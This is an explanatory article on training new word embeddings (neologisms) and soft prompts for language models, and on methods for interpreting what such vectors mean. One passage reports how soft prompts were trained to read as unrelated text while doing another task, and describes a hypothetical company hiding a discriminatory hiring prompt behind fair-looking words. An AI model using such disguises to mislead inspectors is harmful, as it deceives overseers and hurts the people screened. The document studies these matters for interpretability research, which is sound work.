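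The extra phrasings matter more. A word trained only on "Give me a ~c answer" scored 101% on that request, averaged over the same five concepts, but 75% on reworded requests, such as to answer "in a ~c manner". Training on varied phrasings raised the score on reworded requests to 96%, and adding the penalty raised it to 105%. The basic recipe therefore ties the word partly to the sentence it was trained on, as one would expect from the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning comes from the contexts it appears in.

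Training an embedding may not be necessary, since language models can also learn a new word from examples in the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues put ten questions in the prompt, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and asked the model to use the new word accordingly. Over the same five concepts, Gemma closed 46% of the gap this way, compared with 101% with trained embeddings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, closed 96% with the ten examples.

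The 96% average needs some care because it includes 140% for "like" and 41% for wrong answers, and capping each score at 100% lowers it to 85%. It also compares two different models, because nobody trained an embedding for Gemini here. Still, training seems to make up for a weakness in small models that larger ones may not have. For larger models, the remaining advantage would then be a shorter prompt. If the rejected answers ran to Gemma's usual length of nearly 800 words, the ten examples would add about 8,000 words to every prompt, while a trained word adds one token.

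### Length, variety and "good"

The position paper's three small experiments came earlier and used an older, smaller Gemma with about 2 billion parameters. In the first, Hewitt and colleagues wanted the model to write between 400 and 600 words, or between 600 and 1,000, which it couldn't do when asked in plain English. Before they trained the new word, the model missed the target on every test question. The new word replaced *ensure* in "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words", and this time they copied its starting values from *ensure*.

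To get chosen replies, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 700 LIMA questions, then told it how many words to add or cut until each answer hit the target length. Gemini's first attempt became the rejected reply. With the trained word, many more of Gemma's answers fell within the length limits. The limits were still stated in English, so the word meant something closer to "actually follow the limit" than "long".

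Quality is another matter. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma with the new word reached the required length, but the recipe lists ladyfingers among the ingredients and then never uses them. (In fairness, the untrained model's recipe for "espresso-soaked ladyfingers" contains no espresso.)

The second experiment was about variety. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at up to four earlier answers to a question and wrote a different one. Its newest answer was the chosen reply and the previous one the rejected reply, and the new word replaced *give* in requests like "give me your third response". The team then tested the word on a guessing game in which the model had to find a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random has a 69% chance of hitting the right number within ten tries, since

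$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.69$$

Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance of guessing the right number was only about 20%, roughly two numbers out of nine. The new word made the guesses much more varied. But picking digits is a very small test of variety, and it is weak evidence that the word would produce a wider range of good poems, the sort of use the team had in mind.

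Unlike these two experiments, which taught the machine a human concept, the third aimed to give people a word for one of the machine's own. The team gave Gemma 50 LIMA questions, sampled seven answers to each, and had Gemma grade its own answers from 1 to 5. They used the best-graded answer as the chosen reply and the worst-graded as the rejected one, dropping any question on which all seven answers tied. The prompt ended "Give me a response you think is ~good", so the new word came to stand for whatever Gemma rates highly.

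Afterwards they sampled 50 answers to requests for something "extremely" good in this sense, and 50 for something "extremely not" good. Gemma graded the first set 3.8 on average and the second 3.2. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4. In the tiramisu example, the "good" answer was an effusive recipe, and the "not good" answer was a refusal on the grounds that cooking with hazardous ingredients is unwise.

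That is a small but real discovery about the model, because Gemma tends to give low grades to refusals and to answers that dispute a question's premise, even when the premise deserves to be disputed. But Hewitt and colleagues could see this by reading Gemma's grades, without training a word. They also don't report a score for the same request with the ordinary word *good*, which might have worked as well.

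### A new word against fine-tuning and plain requests

Park and colleagues provided a version of that missing comparison in December 2025, for two other words. They used Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers. The word ~short stood for answers under 50 words, and ~kidmode stood for answers that a grade-school child could follow. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the training replies for all 1,030 questions in LIMA's training set, and the team tested on 300 more questions.

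They compared the words with two alternatives. The first was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and adds a small trained correction to them. Here the corrections went into the attention parts of every layer and totaled 3.4 million numbers, 832 times as many as one new word has. The second was to prompt Mistral with the English instruction that GPT-4o-mini had received when it wrote the training replies.

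| Method | Average words (~short) | Gap closure | Child-friendliness, 1–10 (~kidmode) | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Training examples | 41.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |
| Plain prompting | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| New word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |

The new word beat LoRA on both concepts, but this is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The fine-tuned ~short model often repeated the same sentences until it hit the 2,000-token limit, which made its answers longer on average than the default model's. Its median answer had 75.5 words, for a gap closure of 86.9%. Such loops usually mean that something went wrong in training. Park and colleagues used the same settings for both methods without searching for ones that suit LoRA, which they acknowledge limits the comparison. The settings may not have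 suited the new words either, since the step size was 0.0001, two hundred times smaller than the one Hewitt and colleagues had picked.

Training only a new word also reduced training time by less than it reduced the number of trained parameters. One pass through the data took about 50 minutes for the ~short word and 80 for LoRA, because the program has to run the calculation back through every layer whether it adjusts 4,096 numbers or 3.4 million.

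To check whether making the model comply had made its answers worse, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate every answer for accuracy and relevance. All methods got a median of 9 out of 10. The default model scored best on average, and each new word used on its own scored slightly higher than prompting or LoRA.

### What the word adds

In Park and colleagues' table, plain prompting matched the new word on ~short and scored 16 points higher on ~kidmode, even though it required no training.

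For nearly all these words, someone first wrote an English instruction, a stronger model followed it, and gradient descent then fitted a vector to the results. If the smaller model can already follow that instruction, the word adds little. In Hewitt and colleagues' tests on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, the training examples were Gemma's own replies to English prompts, and the new words roughly matched those replies on four concepts out of five. For their seven simpler concepts, Hewitt and colleagues don't report how Gemma does when given the English instructions directly, so the 92% average can't show that the words beat prompting.

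Plain English sometimes fails, as it did with the older Gemma's word limits. It also failed to produce the terse tone of the single-sentence neologism. The neologism had picked up that tone from its examples, but the people who requested the examples had left it out of their description. A better description might have worked, but they would first have had to notice what was missing.

So a new word is more likely to offer an advantage when its examples don't come from an English instruction. The word for Gemma's own idea of a good answer is one such case, because its examples were chosen using Gemma's grades. Hewitt and colleagues later trained a similar word for answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability. Words like these can stand for patterns that nobody has described, as the case for machine concepts requires, but a 0.6-point difference in Gemma's self-assigned grades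 is weak evidence so far.

*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) uses new words to teach a model skills, training each word on a curated dataset for one skill. If the words do teach skills, that would be a stronger argument for training words than shorter answers are, since a one-line request is unlikely to convey a skill. But the frozen layers still do all the computing, so a word that appears to teach a skill may instead be drawing on abilities that the model already had and that no ordinary prompt had combined.

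## Reading the meaning of a learned vector

People can't tell from the numbers in a trained neologism's vector whether it stands for flattery or brevity, so they have to guess the concept from the model's replies. Being able to read the vector directly would help most with words like the one for Gemma's own idea of a good answer.

Most of the evidence on whether this is possible comes from soft prompts.

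### Trained vectors in front of every input

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed training a soft prompt for each task and leaving the model itself alone. They worked with T5, a family of Google language models. Let $X$ hold the embeddings of the $n$ tokens in an input, and let $P$ hold $p$ trained vectors of the same width. The model then receives the longer sequence

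$$[P; X]$$

and gradient descent changes only $P$. For the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors comes to 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompts of 100 vectors did as well with this model as retraining all its parameters. Even a single vector gave strong results.

A one-vector soft prompt is nearly the same as a neologism, but Hewitt and colleagues point out in their position paper that the soft prompt goes before every input and is not meant to be interpreted. Users choose where to write a neologism, and the sentence around it may make it easier to interpret, because only some kinds of meaning fit the gap in "Give me a ~c answer". A soft prompt has no such sentence around it and could encode anything that helps with the task.

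### The nearest words

The obvious way to read a trained vector is to look up which ordinary words have similar embeddings. Lester and colleagues did this for each vector in their prompts, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors. The five nearest tokens were often related. For one vector they were *Technology*, *technology*, *Technologies*, *technological* and *technologies*, and for another they were *entirely*, *completely*, *totally*, *altogether* and *100%*. Vectors drawn at random from the embedding space had no such clusters, so the trained vectors were at least word-like.

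It was less clear how the words related to the task. The nearest words to a whole prompt's vectors made little sense when read in order. A prompt for yes/no reading questions had many neighbours like *science* and *engineering*, and about a fifth of those questions were on nature or science, so the prompt may have been setting a topic. When the team started the vectors at the embeddings of a task's possible answers, those answers were often still among the neighbours after training. This could be because the vectors hadn't moved far, but the answers also appeared near vectors that had started from random values, which is better evidence that the prompts were storing them.

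A neologism's nearest words may reflect where its vector started. The vector for ~short began as a copy of *accurate*, so finding *accurate* nearby after training would reveal nothing about what ~short had come to mean. The nearest word may also be too far away to be informative, since every vector has a nearest word and neologism training can produce unusually long vectors.

### Prompts that read as something else

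Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be completely wrong. They set out to train soft prompts that did one task well while their nearest words spelled out a text of the experimenters' choosing. To do this they added a term to the usual loss:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert p_i - e_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell(P)$ is the ordinary loss on the task, $L$ is the number of vectors in the prompt, $p_i$ is the $i$-th trained vector and $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token in the chosen text. The second term pulls each vector toward the embedding of its assigned token, with strength $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary prompt tuning. The team found that $\gamma = 0.01$ worked well for every task.

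The experiments used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks such as judging film reviews or sorting news by topic. Each task was paired with 62 irrelevant texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of text. Averaged over the five tasks, the nearest words had about 94% word overlap with the chosen text, and accuracy was less than 2% below that of a prompt trained without the extra term. The worst result was on a task about question types, with 86% overlap and a 2.3% drop in accuracy.

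One of these prompts sorted news stories with 89% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt, although its nearest words were a line of computer code for keeping a number within limits. The team also wrote accurate descriptions of the five tasks and trained prompts toward those. These prompts lost 1.6% accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts trained toward the irrelevant texts, so they did no better when their nearest words described the task.

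This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest word. Suppose the embedding $e$ of some word is at least $2r$ away from the embedding $v$ of every other word. For any vector $p$ less than $r$ away from $e$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert p - v \rVert \;\geq\; \lVert e - v \rVert - \lVert p - e \rVert \;>\; 2r - r \;=\; r \;>\; \lVert p - e \rVert$$

so $p$ is closer to $e$ than to any other word. Every vector in that ball reads as the same word. In GPT-2 Large a vector has 1,280 numbers, so training can move it in 1,280 independent directions without leaving the ball, and a prompt of 14 vectors offers 17,920. Training needs to find only a few that help with the task. The vectors also enter below the first layer, and Khashabi and colleagues argue that a deep stack of layers can turn small differences there into very different behaviour. Their experiments fit this. The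 accuracy lost to the constraint fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which is bad news for anyone hoping to read the prompts of bigger models.

They describe how a company could abuse this. It might sell a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority, and show customers the prompt's nearest words, which describe a fair procedure.

The result may not apply to neologisms, for two reasons. Prompts of only four vectors were much harder to disguise, with an overlap below 60%, and a neologism is a single vector. Khashabi and colleagues also forced the mismatch, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, found a mismatch that nobody had forced. The team trained four prompts of ten vectors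 each, two that made a small model add short lists of numbers without any instruction and two that made it multiply them. The prompts gave the exact answer between 86% and 100% of the time. All forty vectors had the same nearest neighbour, a rare symbol from musical notation, so nearest neighbours could not distinguish the addition prompts from the multiplication prompts.

Neighbours are sometimes useful. In the same study's main experiments, on finding objects in images, the team replaced each trained vector with its nearest ordinary token. Across nine sets of images, the replacements kept about a quarter of the improvement from the trained prompts. The team had to test the replacements to learn this, because a list of neighbours looks much the same whether it captures a quarter of what a vector does or nothing.

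### Patching the prompt into a description

A language model can evidently use a soft prompt, so another approach is to have the model describe it. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces a method for this called InSPEcT, which relies on patching, or copying activations from one run of a model into another.

The first run processes the soft prompt, and the program saves the activations at the soft prompt's positions after some layer $\ell$. The second run gets a text prompt that lists a few descriptions of other tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and ends with a row of placeholder x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt. At some layer $\ell^*$ the program overwrites the activations of the x's with the saved ones. The model then continues the text. If it treats the soft prompt as a description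 of a task, it should write out that description in the same style as the others.

Ramati and colleagues tried this on two of Meta's Llama models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. The best descriptions named every category in a task. For a prompt that separated opinions from facts, the model wrote "subjective opinion or objective fact?". Other descriptions were poor, including one that began "yeah (100%), great (80%), okay (60%), meh (40%)". Descriptions generally improved as the prompts performed better on their tasks.

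The method's most interesting use was finding a flaw. The team trained prompts on a dataset of sentence pairs in which certain words tend to occur with certain answers, so a model can learn to guess from the words. When they asked for the features a prompt was using, these giveaway words appeared in the output more often than before training, while two comparison groups of words became slightly rarer. Prompts whose descriptions contained a giveaway word also leaned toward the matching answer, and the others on average did not. This match between the descriptions and separately checked behaviour is much stronger evidence than a plausible-sounding description.

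The weak point is the choice of layers. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of $\ell$ and $\ell^*$, and Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that most pairs produce nonsense. They reran InSPEcT on Llama 3.1 8B and searched all the pairs, which took about 25 minutes of computing per task. The best pair recovered every category on three of the original five tasks, but only 16% on the question-type task. On a new collection of tasks, the pair that had scored best in the search recovered none.

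This search picks the pair whose output best matches a correct description, so someone has to know the answer already. For a concept that nobody has described there is nothing to match. A search this large will also find matches by luck. If each pair had a 1 in 500 chance of producing the right category names by accident, and the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

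$$1 - \left(\tfrac{499}{500}\right)^{1024} \approx 87\%$$

### Training prompts to be readable

One could train a prompt to be readable from the start instead of translating an unreadable one. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires such a prompt to be faithful, meaning that its nearest words reflect what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can make sense of those words. Khashabi and colleagues' disguised prompts could be scrutable without being faithful.

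Patel and colleagues guaranteed faithfulness by building the prompt out of real tokens, so that the text and the prompt are the same thing. To encourage scrutability they penalised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the prompt's $L$ tokens, and the probabilities come from a separate model, GPT-2 XL. Gibberish has much higher perplexity than ordinary English.

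An existing program that searches for good prompts by trial and reward wrote prompts for a small model to classify film reviews. Without a penalty for high perplexity, the sample five-token prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", and accuracy was 81%. With a light penalty, it was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy was 71%. When the program optimized only for low perplexity, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance for two categories. With 15 tokens and a light penalty, the sample prompt was mostly the word *Manager* repeated.

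Patel and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between performance and readability, but their experiments support a narrower claim. They used a very small model, and perplexity was a poor measure of readability, since text that repeats one word is easy to predict but explains nothing. A prompt like "Classify this film review as positive or negative" would score well on perplexity and be easy to understand. The search may have failed to find such a prompt because of how it worked or because the model was weak at following instructions.

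The first prompt still shows that having the exact text of a prompt isn't enough to understand it. It consists entirely of real words, yet it is unclear why "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" should help a model judge films.

### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues took the most direct approach and trained a model to translate soft prompts into English. Supervised training requires many soft prompts paired with correct descriptions, so they first made thousands of soft prompts.

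They built two collections of tasks. For the first, another language model invented 5,500 classification tasks, each with five related categories, such as *music*, *films*, *books*, *art* and *software*, and 100 example sentences per category. The second used 635 varied language tasks with written instructions from an existing set, 539 for training and 96 for testing. For every task they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each collection to take a soft prompt as input and produce the task's category names or written instructions.

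On classification tasks held out from training, the translator recovered 80% of the category names on average. For a prompt that sorted sentences about instruments, it wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo", which includes all five correct names and three extra ones. A model probably couldn't guess names like these without information from the vectors. The translator also named all five categories (*pity*, *empathy*, *compassion*, *mercy*, *sorrow*) for a soft prompt that was right only 41% of the time.

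The varied tasks were harder. To test the translations, the team used them as prompts in place of the soft prompts and measured how much the model's output overlapped with the correct output. For each task they sampled ten translations and kept the one that did best on the training examples. The kept translations scored 0.22 on the test examples, against 0.7 for the soft prompts, so they retained about 32% of the performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt that only asked for the best prediction, and a quarter did at least as well as the original written instruction.

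The 32% understates how well the translator did, because the true instructions didn't do much better. They scored only 0.24 in a check on the training tasks. Most of the gap therefore comes from comparing any short description with 81,920 trained numbers, which may also encode the answer format and many small patterns in the dataset. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to name what a task is but had no examples showing how the soft prompt gets the model to do it.

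The translator's mistakes are hard to spot because they are well written. When given a prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale, the general translator produced a clear instruction for sorting messages into invitations, requests for retweets and other information.

A more basic limitation for neologisms is that the translator is trained on concepts that already have descriptions. Given a vector for something no one has put into words, it will still write a fluent sentence, probably about the most similar task in its training data. It also works only for the model whose prompts it was trained on, so each new model would need its own translator.

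### How much comes from the vector

The Carnegie Mellon and Apple researchers included a control that most of this work lacks. They trained vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, find objects in 20 specialised kinds of pictures, such as aerial photographs and scanned documents. For each kind, they trained one to three vectors using ten labelled images, and placed the vectors between the image and the text of the request.

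Asking the model directly what the vectors meant didn't work, because it usually treated them as the blank space whose embedding they had started from. Instead, with the vectors in place, the team had the model describe the objects to be found in each training image. They then had it condense the descriptions into a single instruction, which they gave to the original model without the trained vectors. As a control, they repeated the procedure but left the vectors out of the first step as well.

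| What the model received | Average detection score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Names plus handwritten instructions | 11.3 |
| Instruction from the recipe, without the trained vectors | 12.2 |
| Instruction from the recipe, with the trained vectors | 12.5 |
| The trained vectors themselves | 14.7 |

Without the control, this would have looked like a success. The recovered text beat the handwritten instructions and tied with the best of the automatic prompt-writing methods that the team tried. But the recipe alone accounts for 12.2 of the 12.5 points, and the trained vectors for 0.3. They helped on ten of the 20 kinds of images, by 1.9 points on average, and hurt on the other ten, by 1.4. The gain was largest for aerial photographs, at 4.1 points, which may be real, since the model does badly on those without help. An average of 0.3 could easily be noise, however.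 When the team retrained nine of the prompts from different random starting conditions, the scores typically varied by 28% of their mean. (The last row is a little flattering, because the team used the test images to choose between two positions for the vectors.)

The vectors contained more than the written instruction. When the team moved both to a newer version of Qwen, the vectors beat the instruction on 18 of the 20 kinds of images.

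A good description doesn't necessarily come from the vector, because the model can also draw on the example images, its general knowledge or the wording of the question. The only way to find out is to repeat the procedure without the vector, or with a different one, and compare the results. For example, InSPEcT described the task of a soft prompt about instruments as deciding whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. Almost the same task appears in the list of example descriptions that Ramati and colleagues wrote for the method, so the model was most likely repeating its own prompt.

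The arithmetic prompts include a comparison of this kind. When asked about the vectors alone, the small model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. When a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it usually named the right operation. The same questions led it to name multiplication for one prompt and addition for another, so the difference must have come from the vectors. However, with one of the addition prompts, the model often described its task as continuing a sequence, even though it gave the right answer 96% of the time.

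Kongsomjit and colleagues compared their translations with a generic prompt, which tests whether the translations are useful. Giving the translator the soft prompt from a different task would test whether the translation depends on the vector, and a drop in score would be good evidence that it does. The same distinction applies to neologisms. One can replace the new word in the prompt with a description and see whether the same behaviour follows, but success would show only that the description works. To find out whether the description came from the trained embedding, one would also have to ask the same questions about the embedding before training.

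## Asking the model what its new word means

A neologism fits into an ordinary sentence, so a user can ask the model what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues call the model's answer a self-verbalization. They first asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word, and the reply began badly. Gemma described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", pronounced "ti-ak-o-i", and offered *no*, *lack*, *absence*, *negation*, *denial*, *un-*, *without*, *not*, *zero* and *void*.

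The word isn't Greek, but the made-up pronunciation is evidence that Gemma couldn't see the team's label for it, ~singlesentence, which would have revealed the meaning.

### "Give me a lack answer"

The team had been hoping for something like *short* or *concise*, and according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* they took *lack* for a negative result. Then they tried it out. They put "Give me a lack answer" after ordinary questions, with no trained word anywhere in the prompt, and Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so *lack* closed

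$$\frac{42.9 - 15.8}{42.9 - 1.2} = \frac{27.1}{41.7} \approx 65\%$$

of the gap. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma's whole method was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

The word *lack* also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the neologism. Its median reply length dropped from 37 sentences to 4, though this isn't directly comparable with the drop for Gemma, which was measured in means. Hewitt and colleagues coined the term "machine-only synonym" for words like this, which affect a model as the neologism does, although people see no link in meaning. They also checked whether the effect could come from *lack* sharing a fragment with a word for brevity, such as *laconic*, and found no such overlap.

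Calling a word "machine-only" is partly a claim about people, but the paper reports no test on people. Someone asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that it should leave a lot out. The transfer to Gemini is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Google built both models and may have trained them on some of the same text.

### Synonyms, a questionnaire and a test

The main experiment used standardised prompts. Each asked Gemma to list five synonyms for the new word before answering, and ended with "Give me a ~c answer", the phrase from training, so that the word appeared in its familiar context. Some prompts also gave a reason for the request ("I'm trying to understand your behavior"). The researchers began Gemma's reply with "Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms for ~c:" and let it continue from there. This opening commits the model to answering the question without hinting at any particular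 synonym.

A single word can't convey much, so they also wrote a questionnaire with four questions, each in three versions that differ only in the reason given for asking. The questions ask Gemma to give synonyms, describe what such responses are, describe the sentiment with which it will respond, and write an instruction that would cause its behaviour. Each question has its own forced opening for Gemma's answer. Gemma then answered nearly the same questions without the new word. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed both sets of answers into a single instruction, usually a paragraph long.

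Hewitt and colleagues checked the results with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the neologism in the prompt with a synonym or with Gemini's instruction, and measured how much of the gap the replies closed. The table lists the scores and the word whose embedding the team copied to initialize each vector.

| Concept | Starting word | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
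|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | *accurate* | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% (*voluminous*) |
| Short answers | *accurate* | 105% | 110% | 36% (*exact*) | 58% (*identical*) |
| One sentence | *accurate* | 98% | 98% | 86% (*statement*) | 86% (*statement*) |
| Using "like" a lot | *single* | 103% | 32% | 2% (*solitary*) | 5% (*single*) |
| Flattery | *single* | 103% | 100% | 17% (*unmatched*) | 33% (*unparalleled*) |
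| Refusal | *single* | 95% | 76% | 23% (*ineffective*) | 44% (*nonfunctional*) |
| Wrong answers | *single* | 103% | 127% | 13% (*small*) | 24% (*tiny*) |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, and their average falls only to 78% when every score is capped at 100%. Single synonyms did much worse. Even the 39% for the best synonyms overstates how well they did, because each was chosen after the scores were known.

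Gemma's most sensible synonyms were those for the long-answer word. It gave *detailed*, *extensive*, *lengthy* and *voluminous*. Yet "Give me a detailed answer" produced replies averaging 733 words, fewer than the 778 that Gemma writes by default. An accurate description can therefore get a low plug-in score, because the test measures whether the description works as an instruction to that particular model, and Gemma is poor at writing more when told to.

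The phrase "Give me a ___ answer" may also shorten replies whatever word fills the gap. Gemma gave five synonyms for the short-answer word (*exact*, *precise*, *accurate*, *identical* and *corresponding*). None of them means short, yet each cut replies by between 24% and 52%. Putting random words in the same gap would test this, but Hewitt and colleagues don't report doing so, either for these synonyms or for *lack*. Their closest result is for *record*, which Gemma suggested for the single-sentence word and which left replies at 42.8 sentences. So an odd word doesn't always shorten the answer, and *lack* probably has some effect of its own, though a single comparison word is weak evidence for that.

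### The word each vector started from

Many of Gemma's synonyms for a new word resemble the word its vector was copied from. The short-answer vector began as a copy of *accurate*, and Gemma described it as *exact*, *precise* and *accurate*. The "like" vector began as a copy of *single*, and its synonyms were *solitary*, *lone*, *isolated*, *single* and *alone*, which have nothing to do with saying "like" a lot. Part of the original meaning probably survives training. In one questionnaire answer about the single-sentence word, Gemma offered an example of an "accurate" answer, "as you requested", although the prompt didn't contain the word "accurate".

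Gemma listed the starting words among its synonyms, so the team tested two of them, *accurate* and *single*. For short answers, *accurate* closed 27% of the gap and *exact* closed 36%, so *exact* added little. For the "like" word, *single* was the best of the five, closing 5% of the gap.

The starting word can't explain everything, however. Three of the vectors began as *accurate*, and Gemma gave a different list for each. The list for the long-answer word is correct and has little to do with *accurate*. For the flattery word, which began as *single*, Gemma gave *unmatched*, *unrivaled* and *unique*, which look like a blend of "single" and praise. Training must have added something to these vectors that Gemma could put into words. How much it added is unclear, because Hewitt and colleagues don't report asking the same questions about an untrained copy of the starting word.

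Park and colleagues started the vectors for both ~short and ~kidmode, their word for answers that a child could follow, from *general*. Mistral 7B described ~short as *brief*, *momentary*, *fleeting* and *succinct*, and ~kidmode as *childlike*, *innocent*, *uncomplicated* and *simple*. None of these resembles *general*. *Momentary* and *fleeting* describe time rather than text, so Mistral seems to have been listing synonyms for something like the ordinary word *short*, with all its senses.

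When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe ~kidmode answers, it sometimes used words that don't exist, namely *Mutexpoitary* and *Poornessily*, which it explained as making things "simple and easy to understand for everyone". They checked that Mistral had built these words out of several tokens, and they suggest that *Poornessily* may combine *poor*, in the sense of unadorned, with an adverb ending. They also suggest that Mistral may have been trying to write ~kidmode and garbling it, since it had never had to produce that word in training and, unlike Hewitt and colleagues, they hadn't blocked it from doing so. This second explanation seems more likely. Either way, an invented word is little use as a definition, because whoever asked has to work out what it means too.

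### What the summariser could see

Gemini, not Gemma, wrote the long descriptions that scored 83%, and it based them on transcripts in which Gemma often showed the behavior that the new word causes.

The transcripts for the "like" word are the clearest case. Gemma described these responses as focusing on individual elements, a single thought at a time, which again echoes the starting word. But some of its answers used "like" in nearly every clause. Gemini's instruction combined the two, specifying a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" with frequent use of "like" and "you know?". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini drew on Gemma's actual writing rather than its description. The instruction raised "like" from 0.3% to 3.1% of words, compared with 9.3% for the trained word, and most of that increase probably comes from what Gemini picked up from Gemma's writing.

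Flattery scored 100%, but the transcripts show the same problem. In one reply, Gemma described ~flattery responses as overly formal and "almost robotic". In two others, it described a playful way of dodging questions. Its replies about sentiment came closer, mentioning warmth and "a touch of playful admiration" while also telling the user how brilliant they were. Gemini's instruction was to begin with a warm compliment on the user's intelligence, which a reader could have inferred from the compliments in those replies.

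That is still a useful description, but you can get it without self-reports. A fair comparison would have Gemini write an instruction using only Gemma's ordinary replies to requests containing the word, then check whether the questionnaire adds anything. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

### When the scores match and the replies don't

The description of the wrong-answer word scored 127%, well above the word itself. Gemini had written that answers should often be one randomly selected word or a random string of characters, without complete sentences. This is a different kind of wrong answer from the training examples, whose instruction had asked for a factually wrong or fatally flawed answer. A judge rating incorrectness from 1 to 10 will give random characters a high mark, and replies that followed the description averaged 9.3, compared with 7.8 for the neologism.

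Refusals have the same problem. In the training examples, the model declined and made up an excuse. Gemini's instruction doesn't mention an excuse. It calls for a rigid, procedural persona that gives truncated phrases and stray symbols, yet it still scored 76%. (According to the paper's text, the synonym *nonfunctional* caused incorrect answers, but the tables list the word under refusals.) The description of the short-answer word produced replies of 23 words, compared with 54 for the word itself.

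Each of these scores measures one property of a reply, so two quite different kinds of reply can get the same score. In a stricter test, a judge would try to tell replies produced with the neologism from replies produced with the description. If the judge couldn't, the description would have captured much more than the length or rudeness of the replies.

All seven concepts began as English instructions, so a good description shows only that a model can recover a phrase people already had. Hewitt and colleagues don't report a description of the more interesting word, which stands for answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability.

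### Describing behaviour without seeing it described

Gemma's ability is an example of what researchers call out-of-context learning or reasoning. Hewitt and colleagues compare it with work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on behaviours such as choosing risky bets, without any text describing the behaviour. Afterwards the models were more likely to describe themselves with words like *risky*. Most of those tests used structured questions or measured the probability of a word chosen in advance, whereas Gemma answered in its own words.

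Fine-tuning also changes the model, so it might give the model new information about itself, whereas neologism learning leaves Gemma frozen, so any information it has about itself can't have changed. The new word is only an input, which Gemma can interpret much like the embedding of any other word. This makes its ability to describe the word less mysterious, though nobody has worked out when to expect it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* raises the possibility that the ability weakens for tasks that depend less on particular words. The existing results show no clear pattern, because the "like" word depends entirely on one word yet has the worst description of the seven.

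Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested a case in which the training data don't visibly show the behaviour. In subliminal learning, one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They used 10,000 of these sequences to train a soft prompt of 128 vectors in a frozen copy of the same model. Then they put the vectors where the model's standing instructions (its system prompt) normally go, and asked it to repeat those instructions. A summariser can't spot a love of cats in a list of numbers, so any mention of the right animal must come from the vectors or a lucky guess.

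Asking once was unreliable. The model often fell back on a stock phrase like "You are a helpful assistant", or just repeated the question. Hu and colleagues therefore built the description one sentence at a time. At each step the model proposed 64 continuations, and the program kept the four under which the training data were most probable. It repeated this for twelve rounds. The theory behind the scoring is short. Let $s^*$ be the instruction that produced the data, $s$ any candidate and $p_s$ the model's distribution of replies under $s$. The expected loss is

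$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p_{s^*})\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^*} \,\|\, p_s)\big]$$

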